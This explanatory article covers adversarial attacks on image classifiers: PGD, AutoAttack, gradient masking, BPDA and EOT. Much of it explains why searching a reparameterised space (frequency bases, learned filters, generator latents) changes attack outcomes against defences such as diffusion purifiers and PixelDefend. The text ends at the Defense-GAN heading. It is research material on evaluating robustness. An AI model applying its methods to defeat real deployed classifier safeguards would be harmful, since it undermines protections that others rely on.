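# Adversarial attacks that search a transformed parameter space, and what they show about defended models

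## What does it mean to search a transformed parameter space?

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as aeroplane, cat or truck. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gives its highest score to a wrong class. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers described the effect in 2013 and have proposed defences against it ever since, most of which have failed.

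Most attacks change an image's pixels directly. The attacker computes which way to change each pixel value to increase the classifier's error, changes it slightly, and repeats. A smaller group of attacks changes other numbers: the strengths of an image's frequency components, the weights of a filter, or the vector from which a generative model produces a picture. A fixed procedure then turns those numbers into an image. Some of these attacks succeed against defended models on which standard pixel attacks fail. The reason is not obvious, since the classifier receives an image either way.

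### Budgets and threat models

An attack changes an original image x, whose correct class is y, into an altered image x'. The perturbation is δ = x' − x. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count x' as adversarial if the classifier gives its top score to a class other than y, x' is a valid image (every value between 0 and 1), and d(x, x') ≤ ε, where d is a distance and ε is the attacker's budget.

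Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may shift every value by up to eight levels. The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the attacker can use the whole ℓ2 budget to move one value halfway across its range, or spread it over the whole picture at little more than two levels per value. Neither distance tracks human vision closely. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), use both and concede that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly.

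The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may do and may change. In Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and a full description of the defence. If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws. A black-box attacker cannot read weights or gradients, and has to submit images and study the outputs, or else attack a substitute model and hope that the resulting images also fool the target. Athalye and colleagues also object to threat models that cap the attacker's computing time, since a model is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

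Evaluators report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The measured value is an upper bound on the true value, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples within the budget. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, even if weaker attacks have failed.

### The standard pixel attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a widely used attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made its ℓ∞ version standard. In this version, the attacker proceeds as follows.

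1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss L with respect to every pixel value. The loss is large when the classifier is wrong, so the gradient gives the direction in which the error grows fastest.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project back into the budget. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each value to within ε of the original, and then to the range from 0 to 1.
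5. Repeat from step 2.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) )

If an attack starts at x and takes steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, a pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge of the budget on the fourth step and stays there.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients with respect to the input will do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are informative. It is much less clear whether the conjecture holds for a model that first passes its input through a denoiser or a random transformation.

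Even without such additions PGD can fail for dull reasons. Croce and Hein trace many failures to a badly chosen step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes numerically when a model is extremely confident. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it at set checkpoints when progress stalls.
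- Auto-PGD on a loss built from a ratio of differences between class scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search with 5,000 queries per image.

The three white-box attacks run for 100 iterations each, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured robustness. On a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, robust accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack and 41.16% under the second attack. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and for 13 models the gap exceeded ten percentage points.

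Croce and Hein rightly offer AutoAttack only as a minimum test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a defence that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. AutoAttack left it with about 62% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An adaptive attack, which they designed with full knowledge of the defence, left about 11%. Both attacks worked on pixels, so when AutoAttack does poorly against a defence, that doesn't prove the attacker needs different variables.

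### How people defend classifiers

Adversarial training puts attacks into the training loop. At each step the trainer runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights θ so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly:

min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. This defence has held up unusually well. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 model, Athalye and colleagues measured 47%, and AutoAttack later lowered it to 44%. But its protection depends on the budget used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that training on ℓ∞ perturbations alone gives only limited robustness under other distances.

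Input transformation defenses process the image before passing it to an unchanged classifier, to try to destroy the adversarial perturbation. In 2018, Guo and colleagues proposed several such transformations, including cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression, and image quilting, which rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. Many of these operations are not differentiable, which seemed like an advantage at the time.

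Purification is a more ambitious form of preprocessing, in which a generative model replaces the input with a nearby image that looks natural. PixelDefend searches for the most probable image near the input. Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a vector into a realistic picture, and substitutes an image that the generator can produce. The current favourite is the diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps. The defender first mixes the input with random noise,

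x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α shrinks as the diffusion time t* grows, and then runs the denoising steps back to a clean picture. The noise is supposed to swamp the perturbation while leaving the object recognisable. Choosing t* is a compromise: *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) found on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, that longer diffusion gave more robustness and shorter diffusion better accuracy on clean images. Work on these purifiers continues, with *TARO* (2026) a recent entry.

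Randomisation makes the classifier behave unpredictably from one run to the next. Xie and colleagues resized each 299 × 299 image to a random size, then randomly padded it to 331 × 331. Stochastic activation pruning drops random neurons inside the network. The attacker can compute a gradient for one draw of the random numbers, but the classifier will use another. Diffusion purifiers are also random, because they add fresh noise to every input.

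### When the gradient misleads

PGD depends on the gradient pointing towards adversarial examples. In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the gradient does not point towards them. A masked model can look robust under PGD while being no harder to fool than an undefended one. Athalye and colleagues name three causes of gradient masking.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some operation in the defence is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value such as 0.66 with ten digits, 1111110000, one for each threshold. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes none of the digits, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

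Randomised defences produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed from a single random draw is a poor estimate of the average over many draws, so steps based on it change direction inconsistently.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next pass. This makes the computation extremely deep, so the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows very large as it backpropagates. The problem occurs mainly in purifiers. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes AutoAttack's failure against diffusion purification to this effect, along with memory use and randomness.

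Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference relied on one of these effects, and they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, excludes models whose gradients are generally zero and models that run an optimisation loop before producing an output, because standard attacks make them look more robust than they are. The most standardised comparison therefore leaves out some of the defences most relevant here.

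Two repairs keep the search in pixel space. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with a preprocessing step g whose gradient is missing or useless. The attacker runs the real g forwards and, when computing the gradient, pretends that it was some smooth function that behaves similarly. Since a purifier is meant to return nearly the image it received, the simplest substitute is the identity. With f for the classifier and x̂ for the current image:

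∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂  ≈  ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker thus purifies the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the purified version, and applies it to the unpurified one. The true g has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker or stopped working. Using the identity as the substitute, they cut the accuracy of a PixelDefend-protected classifier to 9%, whereas the PixelDefend paper had claimed 46%.

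Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness by averaging. If the defence applies a random transformation t drawn from a distribution T, the attacker follows the gradient of the expected output, and estimates it from k draws:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇f(tᵢ(x))

EOT needed only ten random draws to succeed against stochastic activation pruning. The paper that proposed random resizing and padding had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as computationally impossible, but EOT reduced that defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model in all ten trials.

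BPDA is an approximation, and evaluators have relied on it too heavily. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) observes that most papers on diffusion purifiers treated it as the strongest white-box attack available, largely because the attacker doesn't have to compute the purifier's own gradients. In *DiffBreak* (2024), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu computed those gradients exactly and compared the two methods on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They attacked DiffPure, a widely studied diffusion purifier, and took the final label from a majority vote over ten purified copies. Robust accuracy was 72.27% under BPDA and 39.45% with the exact gradient. Both attacks searched the same variables under the same budget, so a gap this large makes BPDA a weak baseline for judging any new attack.

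### Changing the variables

Athalye and colleagues proposed a third method, for defences whose gradients vanish or explode, in which the attacker searches over a new variable z instead of over pixels. Suppose again that the model computes f(g(x)), where g is a many-step projection onto natural-looking images. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), and the attacker can optimise z without differentiating through g.

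Dropping the condition on g gives the general idea. The attacker writes x' = h(z) and solves

max over z of L(f(h(z)), y), subject to d(x, h(z)) ≤ ε,

with f now standing for the whole defended model. The function h is the reparameterisation map, and the space in which z lives is the transformed parameter space. PGD is the special case h(z) = x + z.

The mildest transformation is a change of variable that loses no information. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner set each pixel to ½(tanh(z) + 1) and searched over z, which keeps the pixel between 0 and 1 for any z. Clipping would also keep pixels in range, but clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, and clipping inside the loss creates flat spots where the search gets stuck.

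A linear basis describes the perturbation as a sum of fixed patterns, with z giving the strength of each. The usual choice is frequency patterns, which range from low frequencies that vary slowly across the image to high frequencies that flip from one pixel to the next. An attacker who keeps only the low frequencies can make only smooth perturbations.

An ordinary blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere. In the learned filters that Kassis and colleagues adapted from an attack on image watermarks, every pixel has its own weights, and the attacker optimises them all. They chain several filters (four on CIFAR-10, covering neighbourhoods from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 pixels) and start from settings that leave the image unchanged. They also optimise a free perturbation δ, applied through the tanh formula before the filters so that the filters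 can spread it over neighbouring pixels.

A generative decoder goes furthest. The attacker optimises a latent code, and a generator G draws the entire picture from it.

| Type of map | How z becomes an image | What z is | Does it reach every image in the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible change of variable | x' = ½(tanh(z) + 1), value by value | One unbounded number per pixel value | Yes, though it only approaches values of exactly 0 and 1 |
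| Linear basis | x' = x + Bz, where the columns of B are fixed patterns | The strength of each pattern | Yes with a complete basis; no if the attacker keeps only some patterns |
| Learned filter | Each pixel becomes a weighted average of its neighbours | The weights at every pixel, sometimes with a free δ | No with weights alone; yes with a free δ, since the filters can leave the image as it is |
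| Generative decoder | x' = G(z) | The latent code | No, only images that G can produce, which may not include the original |

If the map can produce every image within the budget, the same adversarial examples are available to the attacker as in the original space, and only the way the attack searches for them changes. A restricted map excludes some of these examples, so the attack can fail on a model that plain PGD would fool.

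The budget still applies to the finished image, not to z. In pixel space, the attacker can project back into the budget by clipping, but for a curved map such as a generator there is generally no formula for the nearest z that satisfies the constraint. The attacker therefore typically adds a penalty to the loss and discards images that exceed the budget. Kassis and colleagues do this with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, and accept only images within a distance of 0.05. They set no limit on the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. Their attack therefore changes both the search variables and the budget, and either change could explain a drop in robust accuracy from the ℓ∞ figure.

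## Why does a change of parameters change what the search finds?

Suppose first that the map from z to the image is linear, so that δ = Tz for a fixed matrix T. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Tᵀg. A step of size η along it changes z by ηTᵀg, and so changes the perturbation by

Δδ = η T Tᵀ g

A pixel-space attacker would have moved by ηg, so the only effect of the new variables is to multiply the pixel gradient by the matrix P = TTᵀ. (If the attacker minimises a loss, the formula has a minus sign.) In optimisation, this is called preconditioning, and P is the preconditioner. The attacker would get the same sequence of images by keeping the pixels as variables and multiplying every gradient by P.

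Since gᵀPg = ‖Tᵀg‖², which is never negative, a very small step along Pg cannot lower the loss. But if g is zero, so is Pg, so a linear change of variables does not help against thermometer encoding, or any other defence whose gradient is zero, unless the attacker also substitutes a better gradient, as BPDA does.

Suppose the columns of T are a complete set of orthonormal patterns, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to all the others. Then TTᵀ is the identity matrix and the step is ηg again. The standard cosine basis is orthonormal, and so is the Fourier basis with the usual normalisation. Plain gradient ascent on all of an image's cosine coefficients therefore produces exactly the same images as plain gradient ascent on its pixels. Adding momentum doesn't change this. The usual ℓ2 version of PGD rescales the gradient to a fixed length and shrinks δ when it grows too long,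 but it also produces the same images either way because an orthonormal basis preserves lengths.

Working in the frequency domain helps explain an attack's success only if the attacker also scaled the coefficients unequally, dropped some of them, or used an optimiser that treats each coordinate separately.

### A four-pixel example

Take an image that is a single row of four pixels, and use these orthonormal patterns, which are square-wave versions of cosines:

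- b₀ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- b₁ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
- b₂ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)
- b₃ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)

Let the pixel gradient be g = (5, −1, 3, −1). Its strengths along the four patterns are (3, 1, 1, 5), so it is mostly b₃, the finest pattern, plus some overall brightening. With a step size of 1, the first step is as follows.

| Search | Strengths of b₀ to b₃ in the step | Change in the four pixels |
|---|---|---|
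| Plain gradient on pixels | (3, 1, 1, 5) | (5, −1, 3, −1) |
| Plain gradient on all four patterns | (3, 1, 1, 5) | (5, −1, 3, −1) |
| The same, with b₂ and b₃ at half scale | (3, 1, 0.25, 1.25) | (2.75, 1.25, 1.5, 0.5) |
| Plain gradient on b₀ and b₁ only | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 1, 1) |
| Sign step on pixels | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Sign step on all four patterns | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

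Halving the scale of a pattern divides its share of the step by four, because the scale enters once in the gradient and again when z becomes δ. After that rescaling, all four pixels get brighter, although the gradient for the second and fourth is negative. The loss still rises, but favouring coarse patterns makes the immediate increase smaller. The search can still recover the fine patterns in later steps if the gradient keeps pointing towards them. If b₂ and b₃ are removed altogether, it cannot recover them, so the first two pixels always change by the same amount, and so do the last two, however many steps the attacker takes.

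Discarding part of a gradient can help an attack if that part is noise. Suppose a randomised defence has an average gradient of (2, 2, 1, 1), and one draw of its random numbers adds noise of strength 1 along b₂ and 5 along b₃. The attacker then measures (5, −1, 3, −1), and a step in pixel space moves two of the four pixels the wrong way. A search restricted to b₀ and b₁ discards the noise and recovers the average gradient exactly. EOT can also recover it, by averaging many draws. If the useful part of the gradient lay along b₃ and the noise along b₀ and b₁, the restricted search would discard the useful part and keep the noise.

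### Sign steps and Adam

The ℓ∞ version of PGD keeps only the signs of the gradient, so in the table its step depends on the choice of basis. A sign step taken on pixels lies entirely along b₃, while one taken on patterns changes only a single pixel.

*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) describes sign descent as steepest descent under the ℓ∞ norm. Sign descent therefore suits a pixel attack with an ℓ∞ budget. If the loss were exactly linear, ε · sign(g) would raise it more than any other perturbation within that budget. A sign step on frequency coefficients is the best step under a cap on each coefficient, which is a different budget. In the example, both sign steps raise the linearised loss by 10, but the one on patterns changes one pixel by 2. If each pixel can change by at most 1, clipping reduces that step to (1, 0,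 0, 0) and its gain to 5.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, a transformed search can beat sign steps on the pixels only if the loss is clearly nonlinear within the budget or the gradient is inaccurate.

Many attacks use Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. With the usual correction for starting these averages at zero, the first step keeps only the sign of each coordinate's gradient. Xie and colleagues prove that rotating the coordinate system only rotates the path of plain gradient descent, but that this holds for Adam and sign descent only if the rotation just reorders the coordinates. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, adds that it also holds when the signs of coordinates are flipped.

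The difference can be large. When Xie and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 in randomly rotated coordinates, Adam became much slower, even slower than a variant that uses one shared scale for all coordinates. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but had their attention weights in coordinates rotated relative to each other. The two copies diverged at Adam's first step, and by the end of training the products of their attention weights differed by 56%. Both experiments involved training networks, not attacking them, but the theorem applies to any variables, including those an attacker searches over.

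An attack that runs Adam on cosine coefficients therefore differs from plain gradient descent on pixels in both optimizer and basis, even when the basis is complete and equally scaled. Singh's scalar-Adam, which uses one scale for all coordinates, is an easy control. Switching to an orthonormal basis again makes no difference under scalar-Adam, so any advantage that disappears under it came from Adam's rescaling of individual coordinates.

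### Curved maps

A learned filter or a generator is not linear. Let J be the Jacobian of h at the current z, the matrix of partial derivatives of every pixel value with respect to every entry of z. For a small step the argument goes through as before:

Δx' ≈ η J Jᵀ g

The preconditioner JJᵀ now depends on z, so it changes during the search. The formula is also inaccurate for large steps, because the image moves along a curve and J describes only the tangent.

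The search can move the image only in directions allowed by J, the Jacobian of the image with respect to the parameters z. If a generator draws a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 values from a latent code z of 100 numbers, JJᵀ has rank at most 100, so at each step the image can move in at most 100 independent directions. The search also stops wherever Jᵀg = 0, even if g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, is large, because no small change of z then raises the loss to first order. A search over pixels has no such stopping points. The usual remedy is to restart from other latent codes.

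Here g is the defended model's own gradient, except in the third method of Athalye and colleagues. That method leaves the purifier out of the gradient computation and so replaces g with a better gradient, which no preconditioner can do.

### A different path or a different set of images

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill about synthesising images with neural networks, gives four general reasons to choose variables carefully. The choice can make optimisation easier, change the size of the basins of attraction (the regions from which a search runs to a given solution), add constraints, or allow some other object, such as the texture of a 3D model, to be optimised through the images it produces. The first two effects don't change which images the search can reach, but constraints shrink that set, and rendering images from another object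 can replace it with a different one.

The article has a toy case that shows how a basin can change. Two numbers x and y each minimise (v² − 1)², which has minima at v = 1 and v = −1. Start at x = 0.5 and y = −0.1. Descent pushes x up at a rate of 1.50 and y down at 0.40, and the search ends at (1, −1). Now write x = u + s and y = v + s, with s shared between them. Every pair (x, y) is still reachable, but the preconditioner is

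P = [2 1; 1 2]

and each variable now feels the other's gradient. At the same starting point x moves up at 2.60 and y moves up at 0.71. With small steps y crosses zero and the search ends at (1, 1). Neither the loss nor the solutions have changed, only which solution this start leads to.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also explain that preconditioning leaves the minima where they are but stretches or shrinks the basins around them. They generate pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron by searching over Fourier coefficients scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy. The steepest direction in those variables has less high-frequency content than the ordinary gradient, while the ℓ∞ direction has more, as in the four-pixel table. They were not sure whether their variables only sped up the search or led it to other solutions. Ordinary gradient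 descent kept improving for as long as they ran it, but the new variables also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns when no other regulariser was active. They also used Adam, so unequal scaling is not the only possible explanation.

Suppose a pixel attack fails, but an attack using a restricted map finds an adversarial example within the same pixel budget. That image was already in the set the pixel attack could reach, so the pixel attack failed as a search. Dropping coefficients changed the search path and made the example easier to find.

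A change of parameters makes new adversarial examples available only if it enlarges or reshapes the set of permitted images. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) combine ordinary ℓ∞ noise with small displacements of pixels. Displacement has no effect in a flat patch of sky, where noise works well. At a sharp edge, it can replace a pixel with a very different neighbour, which is a larger change than the noise budget permits. They prove that for an image with both kinds of region, the combination can produce images that neither method can produce alone. A drop in accuracy may therefore come from the larger set of permitted images, as with the LPIPS-limited filters of Kassis and colleagues.

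### The tanh change of variable

When the loss clips pixel values to [0, 1], a pixel whose variable has reached 1.3 counts as 1 and its derivative is zero, so the search cannot bring it back. Carlini and Wagner's map, x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1), has a positive derivative for every value of the search variable w.

It can be very small, however. Differentiating gives

dx'/dw = ½(1 − tanh²(w)) = 2x'(1 − x')

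and for plain gradient steps the preconditioner multiplies each pixel's gradient by the square of this. The factor is 0.25 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.032 at a value of 0.9 and 0.0004 at 0.99. The search moves mid-grey pixels more than 600 times as readily as nearly white ones. At exactly 0 or 1 the starting w would be infinite, which is why Carlini and Wagner alter the scaling slightly. Most pixels in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which they ran their comparison, are pure black.

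Adam removes much of this slowdown because it moves every w at roughly the same rate whatever the size of the gradient. How fast a pixel changes is then proportional to the slope 2x'(1 − x') rather than to its square, so the nearly white pixel changes only about 25 times more slowly than a mid-gray one. Carlini and Wagner used Adam almost exclusively. They found that plain gradient descent and momentum reached equally good solutions but took longer.

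Although tanh is popular, Carlini and Wagner's measurements give no reason to prefer it to projection, which clips after each step. They tested 1,000 random instances with a randomly chosen target class. With their best objective, all three methods succeeded every time, and the mean ℓ2 distortion was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. Tanh therefore beat clipping inside the loss, at least with this objective. An objective based on class probabilities instead of raw scores did much worse, with tanh succeeding in 44% of cases and projection in 74%.

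### Adding up images of many resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, the paper that also proposed the defence Zhang and colleagues broke, write the perturbation as a sum of small images:

δ = Σᵣ Uᵣzᵣ

Here zᵣ is an image of r × r pixels, Uᵣ enlarges it to full size by interpolation, and r runs from 1 to 224. The search optimises all 224 images at once with plain gradient steps. The largest component could produce any perturbation by itself, so the change of parameters affects only the path the search takes, not which images it can reach.

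In the four-pixel row, the analogous components have one, two and four pixels, and each is enlarged to four pixels by repeating values. Each pixel then moves by its own gradient, plus the sum of the gradients in its pair, plus the sum of all four gradients. For g = (5, −1, 3, −1), the moves are (15, 9, 11, 7). The preconditioner multiplies pattern b₀ by 7, b₁ by 3, and b₂ and b₃ by 1.

For a full-sized image, P = Σᵣ UᵣUᵣᵀ. A component of resolution r can carry only waves with fewer than r/2 cycles across the picture. With ideal interpolation UᵣUᵣᵀ multiplies those waves by (R/r)², where R = 224 is the full width, and removes all finer ones. A wave with k cycles in its faster-varying direction therefore has a total gain of

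G(k) = Σ over r > 2k of (R/r)² ≈ R²/(2k) − R

The exact sum is about 4,550 at 5 cycles, 2,220 at 10, 1,010 at 20 and 27 at 100. The gain falls roughly as 1/k over the coarse and middle frequencies, and faster near the finest detail.

Published observations agree with this derivation. If the pixel gradient has equal energy at every frequency, the first step has amplitudes proportional to 1/k, and so power proportional to 1/k². Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, measured roughly this slope in images they made with the same decomposition, and natural photographs have a similar slope. (One figure caption in the 2024 paper describes the spectrum as white-noise-like, which contradicts the paper's text.) The derivation also predicts the size of the components. Each entry of Uᵣᵀg is the sum of about (R/r)² pixel gradients. If these gradients are unrelated, their sum grows as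 the square root of their number, which is R/r. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that pixel values in the components do fall off roughly as 1/r.

Fort and Whitaker show that perturbations found through the decomposition look like the target object to a person, while the usual ones look like noise. The decomposition is only partly responsible for this. The attacker also randomly shifts the image and adds noise during the search, and in their step-by-step comparison recognisable buildings began to appear with shifts and noise alone. Still, they found that neither the decomposition nor these random changes were enough without the other. The pictures also involve large changes, often starting from a blank grey image, so they are evidence about which solutions the search tends to find, but provide little evidence about robust accuracy at 8/255.

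The gain depends on which resolutions the attacker includes. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses 8 × 8 as its lowest resolution, so every component can carry waves of fewer than four cycles across the image. The gain is therefore constant below four cycles, and the search does not favor changes in overall brightness over other changes in that range.

### Keeping the image within a pixel budget

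In pixel space, clipping enforces an ℓ∞ budget exactly. An ℓ2 budget is just as easy to enforce with an orthonormal basis, because z and δ have the same length and the attacker can shrink z to fit the budget. An ℓ∞ budget is hard to enforce when a restricted or curved map produces the image.

Suppose the attacker keeps b₀, b₁ and b₂ with strengths (3, 1, 1). The perturbation is (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5), and the budget is 2 per pixel. Clipping gives (2, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5), which contains b₃, the pattern the attacker had excluded, at strength −0.25. In a generator attack, clipping produces a picture that the generator may be unable to draw, which undermines the attack if it relied on the purifier leaving generated pictures unchanged. Clipping also affects the gradient. If the attacker clips inside the loss, clipped pixels contribute nothing to the gradient, and if the gradient ignores the clipping,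 z can drift far from the image that the classifier receives.

Multiplying the whole perturbation by 0.8 gives (2, 1.2, 0.4, 1.2). This stays within the three patterns but shrinks every value because one is too large. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both conditions is about (2, 1.33, 0.67, 1.33). For any linear map, the attacker can compute this perturbation by solving a quadratic programme at every step, but no comparable routine exists for a curved map.

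With a penalty, the attacker leaves the image as h produced it and subtracts from the objective a multiple of the image's distance from the original. The attacker has to find a suitable multiple. Carlini and Wagner minimise distance subject to misclassification, so they weight the misclassification term instead. In their comparison, they searched for its weight with 20 rounds of bisection, each running 10,000 Adam steps. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the image stays within the threat model, so Jordan and colleagues reject any image that ends up outside it. Each rejection counts as a failed attack, so a badly tuned penalty makes the defence look better than it is. Penalising the ℓ∞ distance itself also works poorly, because its gradient involves only the pixel with the largest change. Penalising each pixel's excess over ε avoids this problem.

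The remaining option is to build the budget into the map. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library for attacks and defences, uses a tanh that runs between the lowest and highest value allowed for each pixel:

x' = lo + (hi − lo) · ½(tanh(z) + 1), with lo = max(x − ε, 0) and hi = min(x + ε, 1)

That is the whole method, apart from a small constant that prevents overflow. Any z satisfies the budget, but the curve's slope is smallest at the edge of the budget, where ℓ∞ attacks usually end up. At 99% of ε, the slope is 2% of its value at the centre. It is even smaller for pure black pixels when the attack starts from the original image. For these pixels, lo equals x, so the attack starts at the flat end of the curve, where the slope is about a millionth of a mid-grey pixel's. A random start within the budget avoids this.

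If the attacker instead passes a sum of patterns through the tanh, as δ = ε · tanh(Tz/ε), the tanh distorts the patterns. The four-pixel perturbation becomes (1.70, 1.27, 0.49, 1.27), which again contains b₃, with coefficient −0.18, and doesn't use the full budget on any pixel.

| Method | What it secures | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the finished image | The exact budget | Membership of the restricted set, and the gradient at clipped pixels |
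| Shrink the whole perturbation | The exact budget, and the chosen patterns | Strength at every pixel except the largest |
| Penalty, then rejection | An unaltered output of h | Certainty about the budget, and the computing time spent on tuning |
| Bounded map | The exact budget for every z | Speed near the edge of the budget, and the purity of the patterns |

Image files store pixel values as whole-number levels, which adds another constraint. If ε is a whole number of levels, rounding cannot push the image out of an ℓ∞ budget, but it can undo a narrow misclassification. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases by changing one pixel value at a time, and count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding.

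## How do latent-space searches attack defences that project inputs onto a generative model?

An attacker who searches a generator's latent code can use only images the generator can produce. This usually limits the attack, but it can help against a purifier that replaces every input with an image from a generative model. If the attacker's image already comes from that model, the purifier has nothing to remove. Athalye and colleagues based their reparameterisation on this idea and tried it on Defense-GAN, but their first attempt failed. They broke PixelDefend, a purifier built on the same intuition, using BPDA without a change of variables.

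### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, start from the observation that adversarial examples look improbable to a PixelCNN. This network predicts an image's colour values one at a time, row by row, each from the values before it, and the product of its predictions is the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Adversarial perturbations of up to 8 levels lower this probability, but so does random noise of the same size. That noise reduces a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, so an improbable image doesn't necessarily fool the classifier.

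1. Take the first colour value and list all values within 16 levels of it.
2. Use the PixelCNN to compute the probability of each listed value, given the values already purified.
3. Replace the original value with the most probable one on the list.
4. Repeat for every other value, then pass the result to an unmodified classifier.

This greedy procedure approximates a search for the most probable image within 16 levels of the input. Song and colleagues also tried L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient-based optimiser, but from most random starting points it ended at a less probable image than it began with.

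When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, PixelDefend raised accuracy under the strongest attack Song and colleagues tried from 0% to 46%. Accuracy reached 70% when they also trained the classifier on single-step attacks. The attacks in these tests targeted only the classifier. To attack the whole system, they unrolled the purifier into a single differentiable network and ran an iterative pixel attack through it. This attack took about ten hours for 100 images and returned them unchanged.

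The unrolled network is extremely deep because its longest path passes through the PixelCNN once for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. If the gradient shrinks by 1% at every pass, only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it survives, while 1% growth at every pass multiplies it by about 2 × 10¹³. Step 3 can also make the derivative zero, because shifting the window slightly doesn't change the choice when the most probable value lies well inside it.

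Song and colleagues gave two further reasons to expect that attacks on the whole system would be hard to find. Gradient methods work poorly on the PixelCNN's probabilities, and because the PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately, the changes that make an image probable are largely unrelated to those that make the classifier err. Neither reason matters much if the attacker skips the PixelCNN in the backward pass. The purifier changes each pixel value by at most 16 levels, so the attacker can reasonably approximate it with the identity function when computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues used this approximation to reduce accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.031. They also found that adding PixelDefend to the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues made it no more robust.

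### Defense-GAN

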